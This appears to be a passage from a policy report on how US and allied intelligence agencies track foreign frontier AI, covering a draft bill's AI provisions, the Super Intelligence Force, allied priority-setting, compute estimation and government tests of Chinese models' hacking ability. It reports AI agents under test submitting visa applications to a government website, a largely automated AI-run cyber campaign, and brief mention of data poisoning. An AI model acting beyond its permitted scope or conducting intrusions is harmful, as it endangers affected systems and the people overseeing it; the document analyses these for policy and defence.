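None of the eleven sections orders the agencies to find out what foreign laboratories can build. Six concern the agencies' own use of AI, and two touch on foreign capability. One of those two, section 708, could fairly be counted with the six instead, since its purpose is to protect the agencies' systems.

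Section 703 is a good example of the imbalance. The senators define an agentic AI system as one that, given an objective, works out a sequence of actions and can carry them out directly on information systems, data or outside services. They exclude systems that only advise a human operator. They apply this definition to the agencies' own AI agents, though it would also work for a requirement to collect intelligence on foreign ones. The Director would have a year to review whether existing login and access controls can handle AI agents, including whether officials can trace an agent's actions to the cleared person it works for. Until then he could not let outside departments use intelligence information in such systems.

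The committee would also receive a classified report twice a year on new ways the agencies might use AI, but it has not proposed a similar report on new ways foreign services use AI.

### Section 709 and the export of chips and models

The title's strongest demand for foreign intelligence concerns export policy. Under section 709, the Director would have to send the President and the intelligence committees a written assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology or the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. The National Intelligence Council would write the assessment in coordination with the CIA, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and others.

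The senators define AI technology for this purpose as the trained parameters of American models, equipment for making semiconductors, and the advanced chips and computers in two categories of the export-control list. Their stated policy is to keep the most sophisticated chips and models from adversaries while selling the full range to allies with strict security standards.

Suppose the Commerce Department is considering a licence for 20,000 advanced chips, which a company wants to install in a data centre in the Gulf. The assessment would have to cover, among other things:

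- how well the country controls its own exports of AI technology;
- its companies' and officials' dealings with countries such as China and Russia, and any actual or suspected transfers to them;
- what it would mean for the American lead in frontier AI if the chips moved on to China or Russia;
- the likely uses of the chips, including military, intelligence and domestic surveillance uses;
- whether the intelligence agencies and American companies could detect leaks or violations in near real time;
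- how the agencies would check compliance after the sale.

Most of this concerns the buyer and would reveal little about foreign frontier models, but analysts would need to know about those models for the third item. To judge what 20,000 extra chips would do for a Chinese laboratory, they would need some idea of how many it already has, how efficiently it uses them and how close it is to American developers. Section 709 would therefore create regular demand for that information, although it does not order anyone to collect it.

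The item on near real-time detection is unusual because it would require the agencies to assess how much they can detect. They might find that they could track chips to a data centre but not tell who was renting computing time on them. Congress would then learn of a gap in collection, but the finding would be limited to one country and would not include a plan to close the gap.

The scheme also has practical problems. It would apply to every licence for the covered items, however small the shipment, and the 90-day wait would apply to close allies too. If there are many licences, the National Intelligence Council could spend a lot of its time on routine sales. The scheme would also need the CIA's cooperation, but how far the agency still works with the council is disputed. The assessments would have to be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, but the committee did not require the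 Director to publish them.

### Hostile systems and software flaws

Section 708 would have the head of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, study what happens when an adversary's AI system interacts directly with intelligence systems that contain AI. The senators suggest demonstrations with frontier models in an isolated environment. They want researchers to look for weaknesses that could result from faster AI development abroad, criminals' access to commercial tools that find and exploit flaws, and AI systems interacting with each other during an attack.

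This research is closely related to autonomous cyber operations. But the researchers could do all of it in a US laboratory with American models, so they might learn a great deal about how such an attack would unfold without learning whether any government is preparing one. The work would have to begin within 90 days of enactment, and a briefing to Congress would be due within 180 days, which could leave as little as three months for research. The committee also made the project subject to available appropriations.

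A smaller request in section 710 might produce more information about real attackers. It concerns the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it secret for their own use. The Director of the National Security Agency would have 90 days to brief the committees on how many flaws AI systems are finding, and on whether outside attackers now use AI to find and exploit flaws so fast that the case for disclosure has changed. The draft requires only one briefing, but a useful answer to the second question would need evidence of what hostile groups are doing with AI, in a form that legislators could compare from year to year if they repeated the request.

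The bill's AI title has no provision as probing as section 611, which covers warning of an attack on Taiwan. The classified schedule may fund work on foreign AI, but the public text contains no request for the Director to show whether that funding is adequate.

### The Super Intelligence Force

As DNI, Jay Clayton is responsible for carrying out section 4(e). He had been Director for only two months when Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he has been a corporate lawyer, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and has some experience of cybersecurity but none as an AI researcher.

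Trump's announcement, reported in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), tasks the force with coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead but does not mention collection on foreign AI. The article quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries. If that is the reasoning, he needs to know how far ahead the United States is, and he would have to use his other office to find out.

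The charter is known mainly through the press. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the force will review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements under existing legal authorities. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report such incidents. The final report to Trump is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. Neither list includes foreign programmes, although a review of cybersecurity risks would almost certainly have to consider foreign hackers.

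The force's members include people who read a lot of intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth belong to it, as do its three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Their presence makes it easier for the force to use secret reporting, though no requirement to do so appears in the public accounts.

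It is slightly unclear when the 120 days end. The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, first reported. Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from that meeting, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* gives 4 October as the date the force was established, which would make the report due on 1 February. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* cites a White House statement that the force itself exists for 120 days, so unless Trump extends it, the force may be disbanded before it can check whether its recommendations are followed.

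At the first meeting, the leaders divided the work among three committees. Michael took reporting and response, Kupor took critical infrastructure, and Ferguson took law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary agreement AI executives had signed in September. None of these groups is dedicated to foreign AI.

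The task force also agreed to commission a risk report from the President's science advisers. Stan reports that it will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and uses of AI that are both civilian and military; and "model control and accountability". The White House said the leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

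Two days later Clayton sounded more willing to compel companies. He said in a television interview that the government had to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the force was considering mandatory incident reports. As a domestic example, he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that AI agents being tested by Anthropic had submitted through the State Department's website between May and August 2026. Mandatory reporting could still produce foreign intelligence, because a company might discover that a hostile government was misusing its model, but Clayton presented it as a way to make American companies answer for their products.

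Since then, the Justice Department has paid the most explicit attention to foreign actors. Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's purposes include protecting against the misuse of AI by "foreign state and state-sponsored actors" and by transnational criminal organisations. It will be the department's main contact with Clayton's force.

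Blanche's memorandum binds prosecutors and the department's other offices. If the task force asks, they should notify it when they seek to open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle the matter. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* notes that they can skip this in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to public safety. The FBI, which both collects intelligence and investigates crimes, has a representative on the task force, so evidence from a case could reach people who work on foreign threats. That evidence would mostly concern operations already detected, because prosecutors have very little to investigate when a foreign laboratory is still building an agent and has not yet attacked anyone in the United States.

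## How do other governments set intelligence priorities for AI?

In most countries with a public account of the process, a few senior ministers or leaders approve the intelligence priorities and keep the list secret. Canada published a broad version of its list in 2024, and AI is not among the 14 priorities. Britain does not publish its list, but its analysts regularly publish assessments of how AI is changing hacking, each with a time frame and graded probabilities.

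| | Who sets the priorities | How often | What is public | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers, with advice from the Joint Intelligence Committee | Yearly, by the government's past account | Assessments of AI and hacking | List secret |
| Canada | Cabinet | Every two years | The 14 priorities of 2024, without the detailed requirements | Only in a quotation |
| Australia | The National Security Committee of Cabinet | Periodically | The process in outline | List secret |
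| Netherlands | The Prime Minister and two other ministers | Every four years, with a yearly review | A general text | Details secret |
| China | A Communist Party leadership body | Unknown | Laws and official statements | No public list |

### The United Kingdom

The Joint Intelligence Committee brings the heads of the British intelligence agencies together with senior officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and other departments. It is best known for its assessments, but it also helps draw up the requirements and priorities for intelligence gathering, which ministers approve. This happens every year, whereas the American President's list is scheduled for review every two years. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI has its own entry in the British priorities.

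Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their networks, publishes what it expects AI to do for hackers. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026) extended the projections to 2028.

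The analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Tech Monitor reported that when the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 text, he said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment". So a classified assessment of AI and hacking existed before the public one. This is fair evidence that the subject was on the agencies' agenda by early 2025, but it doesn't show that anyone had told collectors to pursue it.

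The assessments use fixed terms for probability. British intelligence analysts share a yardstick on which each term stands for a range, so "likely" should mean the same in a paper on AI as in one on terrorism. The May 2025 assessment used most of the scale:

| Term | Approximate probability | What the NCSC applied it to in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
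| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely | 55–75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI hacking tools reaching a wider range of states and other groups |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Attackers taking even less time to exploit newly disclosed flaws |

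The judgement that fully automated attacks are unlikely is the most relevant to autonomous cyber operations. The analysts thought skilled people would have to stay involved but would experiment with automating parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or altering malware to avoid detection. On this scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in three or four, and a government could reasonably spend a lot on collection against a danger with those odds.

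Six months later, Anthropic disclosed the largely automated Claude Code campaign. The campaign was consistent with the NCSC's forecast, which covered only full automation, because people still did part of the work. But it came closer to full automation than a reader of the assessment might have expected. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports test results that show faster progress than the institute had estimated in November 2025. The NCSC had warned, however, that technical surprise was likely.

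The NCSC sounded more worried in its annual review of November 2026. The agency thought it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

The 2025 and 2026 judgements are about different events, so they don't show that the odds of an autonomous attack rose from about 30 percent to about 85. The 2026 forecast would come true if a criminal gang used AI-powered malware in one ransomware attack on one water company, even if the gang directed the attack by hand. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a 2026 lecture in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a lower probability for a broader event. He said attackers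 would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

The probability terms also tend to change when others report them. The headline of Constantin's article describes AI malware as "likely" to hit infrastructure, although she correctly writes "highly likely" in the text. The industry body techUK also wrote "likely" in its *NCSC Annual Review*. On the yardstick, this lowers the forecast from 80–90 percent to 55–75 percent.

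The NCSC was more reassuring about the attacks it had already seen. None of the AI use it observed in them enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Its incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, and 337 of those cases needed its support. These reports are a decent sample of the attacks that victims noticed and reported, but a poor sample of those they missed, and they provide little evidence of what a foreign service is still building. The summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is consistent with the lack of new attack types, stating that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

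Horne thought China was the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, and in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he said it "highly likely has the intent" as well. Beijing has repeatedly denied such accusations. The analysts may have had secret reporting on Chinese plans or inferred the intent from earlier Chinese intrusions, but the published wording doesn't show which.

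Four weeks after the review, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If the situation can change that much within a month, a yearly round of priorities is also slow, and British collectors probably depend on being able to change their requirements between rounds.

### Canada

Canada's Cabinet approves the intelligence priorities and renews them every two years, on recommendations from the agencies and the Prime Minister's National Security and Intelligence Advisor. The government first published the list in September 2024 (Government of Canada, *First publication of Canada’s intelligence priorities*, 2024). Earlier versions often contained classified information because they were not written for the public, according to a government backgrounder (Government of Canada, *Canada’s intelligence priorities*, 2024).

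The list itself is in the Privy Council Office's *Canada’s Intelligence Priorities* (2024). (The Privy Council Office is the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet.) Once Cabinet has approved the priorities, the ministers of foreign affairs, national defence and public safety each issue directives to their own agencies. Officials and the users of intelligence then agree on the requirements, which are narrower, and rank them by:

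- the risks to Canada and Canadians;
- the level of the threat;
- the need for Canada to do the collection or analysis itself;
- how feasible it is to produce the intelligence;
- how valuable it could be to Canada's national interests.

The feasibility test could lower AI's priority. An unreleased model in a foreign laboratory may matter a great deal but be very hard to find out about, so officials could rank it low because they expect to fail. The test makes sense for a country with limited resources. In the American system, though, managers can use a known gap in information as a reason to recommend a priority, so the same gap could raise AI's priority in the United States and lower it in Canada.

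The Canadian document mentions AI once, in a 2021 quotation from David Vigneault, then director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, who included it among the Canadian sectors that faced severe threats from foreign states. He was talking about protecting his own country's AI, as President Biden was when he ordered his review of priorities. The document does not mention agentic AI, while climate change, the Arctic and migration are each a separate priority.

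Foreign AI could still fit under several of the 14 headings. Suppose a foreign laboratory is building an agent that can break into power companies. During development, the agent would fit under "Technological Environment and Infrastructure Security", which covers technology developments abroad that could affect Canadian interests. If a government plans to use the agent for sabotage, it belongs under "Sabotage and Cyber Threats", which covers states and their proxies. If a gang steals it, it falls under a third heading, for organised crime and cybercrime. The work might be split among three sets of analysts, none of whom has AI as a main subject.

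AI's absence from the Canadian list therefore shows only that ministers had not made it one of their broad categories in 2024. Collectors may still have been working on the subject, because a question about AI agents would normally be a requirement, and Canada does not publish its requirements. A separate heading for AI would not have shown how much effort it received either, since the Privy Council Office cautions that naming a priority "does not indicate the level of intelligence effort". The list was meant to direct the agencies "into 2025", so under the two-year cycle Cabinet should have renewed it by late 2026, and a newer version might well treat AI differently.

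Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has examined how the government sets intelligence priorities. Its *Review of the Process for Setting Intelligence Priorities* explains that the law bars the committee from seeing Cabinet confidences, which include information used to present proposals to ministers. The committee could therefore examine the procedure but not see what officials had asked Cabinet to approve. The public inquiry into foreign interference released a more detailed account of the procedure, the Privy Council Office's *Canadian Intelligence Prioritization Processes, Background, and Analytic Aids* (2021), a 50-page internal guide.

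### Australia, the Netherlands and the European Union

Australia has a similar system but makes less of it public. The National Security Committee of Cabinet, which the Prime Minister chairs, sets the national intelligence priorities, and the government keeps the list secret. The Office of National Intelligence coordinates the agencies and evaluates how well they serve those priorities. The nearest public equivalent to the NCSC's assessments is the Australian Signals Directorate's annual report on cyber threats.

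In the Netherlands, the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 provides the legal basis for the Integrated Instruction, a document in which the Prime Minister and the ministers of the interior and defence jointly decide what the civilian and military services should investigate. It runs for four years and is reviewed yearly. Because it covers both services, ministers can decide which of them should follow a subject such as a foreign military's use of AI. The government describes the subjects publicly in general terms and keeps the details in a secret annex. A subject as specific as agentic AI would most likely be in the annex, so its absence from the public part would be little evidence that it is not a priority.

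The European Union has an intelligence centre, INTCEN, but no spies abroad and no power to order national agencies to collect intelligence. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. INTCEN's analysts work from reports that national services choose to share, together with diplomatic reporting, satellite images and open sources. They can ask member states about a foreign laboratory and combine the answers into one assessment for the EU's foreign policy chief. If they get no reply, they may not be able to tell whether the national services know nothing or have chosen not to share what they know.

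INTCEN could contribute most on AI through open sources. Its analysts can read research papers and test open-weight models without anyone's permission. But they depend on the few member states with the means to discover a foreign government's plans to use a model.

### China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 puts intelligence work under a central leadership body for national security, in practice a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. This body sets intelligence guidelines and policies, and the agencies are supposed to inform major national decisions. The law's public text does not list subjects for collection, set a timetable for revising such a list, or mention agentic AI.

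Article 7 of the law, which gets the most attention abroad, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. A Chinese AI company would probably find it hard to refuse a request from the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. But the article only creates a duty to help. It does not show that the ministry has asked any particular laboratory for anything, so foreign analysts who cite it as proof of a joint hacking programme read too much into it.

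The ministry has had a public social media account since 2023, and many of its posts advise Chinese citizens on guarding against foreign spies. Its AI warnings include one from 2025 about data poisoning, in which someone plants data in training material to make a model behave badly. These posts are also protective work, and they show what the ministry wants the public to worry about. They are close to useless for judging how hard it collects on American laboratories.

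There is a strong inference that China collects intelligence on foreign frontier AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and an intelligence system that serves national decisions would be expected to report on the main competitor. It is much more speculative to say how high the subject ranks, or whether Chinese officials treat AI hacking agents as a separate matter. Horne's judgement that China is likely to use AI against Britain does not settle either question, because a state can want to use AI in its own operations and still collect little on other countries' AI agents.

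### How allies divide the work

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, have shared signals intelligence since the early Cold War. Each concentrates to some extent on the regions it can reach best, such as the South Pacific for New Zealand. The American directive provides for sharing a version of the priorities matrix with the other four, so they can see roughly what the United States intends to cover and assign their own people elsewhere.

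Dividing the work by region does not suit frontier AI very well. A laboratory could train its model in one country with chips from a second and rent computing time in a third, and no ally's traditional region would cover all of it. Dividing the work by subject or type of source would make more sense, with one ally tracking how chips move and another tracking how criminal groups use AI agents. No public document shows whether the five governments have done this.

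Canada's ranking method shows how intelligence sharing affects what a smaller ally collects. Officials have to ask whether Canada needs to do the collection itself, and they must sometimes conclude that it does not, presumably because an ally already does. Canada also has less reach of its own, because the Canadian Security Intelligence Service may collect foreign intelligence only within Canada, apart from its separate work on threats to Canadian security. To learn what a foreign laboratory's managers intend, Canada would have to rely mainly on intercepted communications, its diplomats and its allies.

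New Zealand's public guidance shows a different kind of dependence, on American AI companies. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, published by the government's cyber security agency, NCSC New Zealand, describes the latest models as excelling in "autonomous task execution" and gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example. The guidance comes close to naming agentic AI, but it is advice to organisations and does not indicate New Zealand's collection priorities. A small country can easily read what an American company publishes about such a model, but it will have more trouble learning what the company has told only the US government.

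Agreement among allies is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same reports. If Britain, Canada and Australia all conclude that a foreign intelligence service has a working hacking agent, they may have reached that view separately or all read the same American intercept. An ally with even a modest source of its own could check the American report, which is a good reason to pay for some collection that appears to duplicate American work.

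President Trump's June 2026 order on foreign AI leaves the United States to choose which findings its allies see. The United States can also stop sharing intelligence for political reasons. In March 2025 it paused wartime intelligence sharing with Ukraine for several days while it pressed the Ukrainian government to negotiate.

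## What can agencies observe of a foreign frontier AI programme?

A frontier AI programme needs chips, electricity, buildings, skilled people, data and algorithms. It produces models, which the laboratory can release, keep for itself or give to an army or intelligence service. Agencies can observe the buildings early and the released models in detail. They have much more trouble observing unreleased models and plans for using them, which are usually what officials most want to know about.

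| | Most useful sources | When evidence tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade records, people in the supply chain, intercepted orders | Months before training |
| Power and buildings | Satellite images, planning and electricity-grid records | A year or more before training |
| Staff | Research papers, job advertisements, people who have left | Months or years before a model |
| Data | Former staff, intercepts, AI companies that notice copying | During training or later |
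| Algorithms | Papers, released code, former staff | Before training if published, otherwise late |
| Released models | The agency's own tests | Within days of release |
| Unreleased models | People inside the laboratory, intercepts | While the laboratory is testing them, if at all |
| Military or intelligence use | Purchase notices, people inside, intercepts | Usually after adoption has begun |

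These timings are rough, and a careful laboratory can delay most of them.

### Chips, power and buildings

A handful of companies make accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, so legal sales can be traced through invoices, licences and customs records. Smuggled chips leave far fewer records. In IAPS's reactions to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, Peter Wildeford cited a Financial Times report that over $1 billion in AI chips had been smuggled into China while the White House was writing the plan. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be about 25,000 accelerators. An analyst who counted only licensed sales would miss all of them. Counting every chip that crossed the border could instead overstate the computing power used for frontier AI, because thousands might be in storage or doing other work, such as running an online shop.

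Developers can also withhold technical details. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, surprised the American technology industry in July 2026 with its Kimi K3 model. WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026) reported that Moonshot had not disclosed what hardware it used, though the company is a partner of the Chinese chip designer Huawei. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* thought the model underscored the limits of US chip controls. They may be right, but the policy lesson depends on which chips Moonshot used. If it used smuggled American chips, the controls need better enforcement, but enforcement would not have stopped a model built on Huawei's chips.

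National totals have the same weakness. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, puts the American share of the world's compute (computing power) at 74.4 percent. Such a figure can include only the clusters of chips that its compilers know about.

Satellites can photograph each stage of a data centre's construction, which makes the building harder to conceal. Heat is a better sign of activity than floor area, because running chips give off heat, while a finished building may go months without chips. But a training site looks much like an ordinary cloud data centre from above. A government could try to hide a programme by splitting it among several smaller sites, using an existing factory or renting computing time abroad.

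### Estimating compute from a power supply

Suppose images and grid records show that a new site can draw 100 megawatts (MW). An analyst can turn this into a rough estimate of how much training the site could support:

1. Each accelerator needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Dividing 100,000 kilowatts by 1.4 gives about 71,000 accelerators.
2. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second, the site's top speed is about 7.1 x 10^19 operations a second.
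3. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, the useful speed is about 2.9 x 10^19.
4. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives a total of about 2.5 x 10^26 operations.

The power supply is the only number here that comes from observation. The analyst has to assume the rest or learn it from other sources, and the answer changes a lot even if only utilisation and duration vary:

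| Utilisation | 50 days | 100 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 x 10^26 | 1.2 x 10^26 | 1.9 x 10^26 |
| 40% | 1.2 x 10^26 | 2.5 x 10^26 | 3.7 x 10^26 |
| 50% | 1.5 x 10^26 | 3.1 x 10^26 | 4.6 x 10^26 |

The highest figure is about seven and a half times the lowest. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, required American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A government could not use this estimate to determine whether a foreign model would have crossed that threshold.

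Mistakes in other assumptions would widen the range. If the chips were half as fast as assumed and half the site served paying customers, the central estimate would fall by three quarters, to about the lowest figure in the table. An engineer who knew which chips the laboratory had bought and how many days the run took would be far more useful than a sharper photograph, which would correct neither assumption.

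Even a perfect estimate of compute would be a weak guide to what a model can do. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have got more out of a smaller model by putting more effort into the later stages of training. The estimate is more useful as an upper limit on the size of the training run that a site could support in a given time.

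### Staff, data and algorithms

Much of what an agency needs to know about a laboratory's people is public. Papers carry their authors' names, and job advertisements show whether a company wants experts in running large clusters or in finding software flaws. Companies that sell shares disclose still more. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was founded by researchers from Tsinghua University in 2019 and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) could therefore give the company's 2025 revenue, $105 million, without any help from spies. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

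A drop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. The same inference is riskier with AI. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a military project, but many companies restrict publication to keep their methods from competitors.

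Training data produces no heat and needs no dedicated building, so an agency would normally have to learn about it from former staff or intercepted messages. Distillation is a partial exception, because the developer of the copied model may notice unusual traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities this way, WTOP News reported. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made a broader accusation against Chinese developers on 8 September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee wrote in a joint report that federal investigations had found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

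Six days after Kimi K3's release, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build the model from Anthropic's Claude Fable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). Beijing calls such claims "groundless".

The dispute matters for judging what a rival could do alone. If a laboratory depends heavily on copying, its latest model is better than it could have built independently, and its progress should slow when American companies close the accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee leans towards this view, finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on extracted capabilities. But proof that a laboratory copied outputs does not show how much they contributed. Borrowing also happens in the other direction. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one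 of its main products on a Moonshot model.

Algorithms are the methods used to build and train a model. Chinese laboratories publish many of them, and the files of an open-weight model reveal its size and structure, but not the experiments that failed or the order in which the developers trained it on different material. An engineer can carry a valuable method in their head, so human sources matter a lot here. An agency also needs someone who can tell whether a stolen document describes a breakthrough or a routine improvement. Egan and colleagues point out that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies, which makes such people hard for a government to hire.

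### Testing the models a rival releases

Agencies can examine an open-weight model directly, as armed forces have long examined rivals' aircraft and missiles, but without having to capture it first. In the summer of 2026, CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading it from a public website and running it on rented servers. The developer could not watch the tests or quietly substitute a weaker model, as it could have done if CAISI had used its online service.

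The AI Action Plan gave CAISI the job of evaluating Chinese frontier models. It published its first evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. As NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised the results, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. (NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department, is CAISI's parent.)

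The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows most clearly what a government can learn this way. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields, which it had chosen before seeing the results. It gave every model comparable budgets and software tools. To check that it was running V4 properly, it also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test. Some of the results were:

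| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: public science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: public software problems | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench: private software tasks | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: semi-private reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |

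DeepSeek's V4 nearly matched the American models on the public science questions but fell well behind on private tasks that DeepSeek had not featured in its own report. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. An agency that relied on DeepSeek's report would have thought the company much closer to the frontier than CAISI's results indicated.

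CAISI combined the tests using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the odds for GPT-5.5 were about 14 times as high. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

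The method treats ability as a single quantity, so it can hide differences between a model's skills. GLM-5.2's overall score resembled that of an American model from December 2025, but CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of a model from February 2026. The second comparison is more relevant to autonomous cyber operations.

Test results also depend on how well the testers use the model. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A foreign hacking group that spends months building software around the model may get better results from it than a government laboratory did in three weeks, so these scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

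Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The evaluators could run only a selection of tests, owing to the way the model was hosted, and they based its overall hacking score on one benchmark of 41 tasks. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over a target, on those tasks. The strongest American models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

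They also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The average understates the danger, because an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success. But the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a real company's network could be much harder to break into.

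CAISI and its British partner published these results a week after K3's release. That is fast for a government, but testing a released model gives no advance warning, and the results soon go out of date. In July, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on the exploit benchmark, against 57 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committee did not name the developer, and an American AI company has a commercial interest in how Washington sees its Chinese competitors. If the claim is right, anyone still planning network defences around the July result would have badly underestimated what Zhipu's models could do.

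The government running the tests also has an interest in the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a gap in performance and security, but his broader claims are political. There is some evidence that CAISI did not tailor its findings to please the government. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven tests.

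This source of public information may disappear. The division, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked the division's officials to report informally to a White House office. Testing may continue in secret, in which case American agencies would lose little, but outsiders would still lose the main official check on what Chinese developers claim.

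### Unreleased models and military use

China could also stop making its models available for foreign agencies to test. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Foreign agencies would then have to find other ways to learn about the models Beijing considered too important to share.

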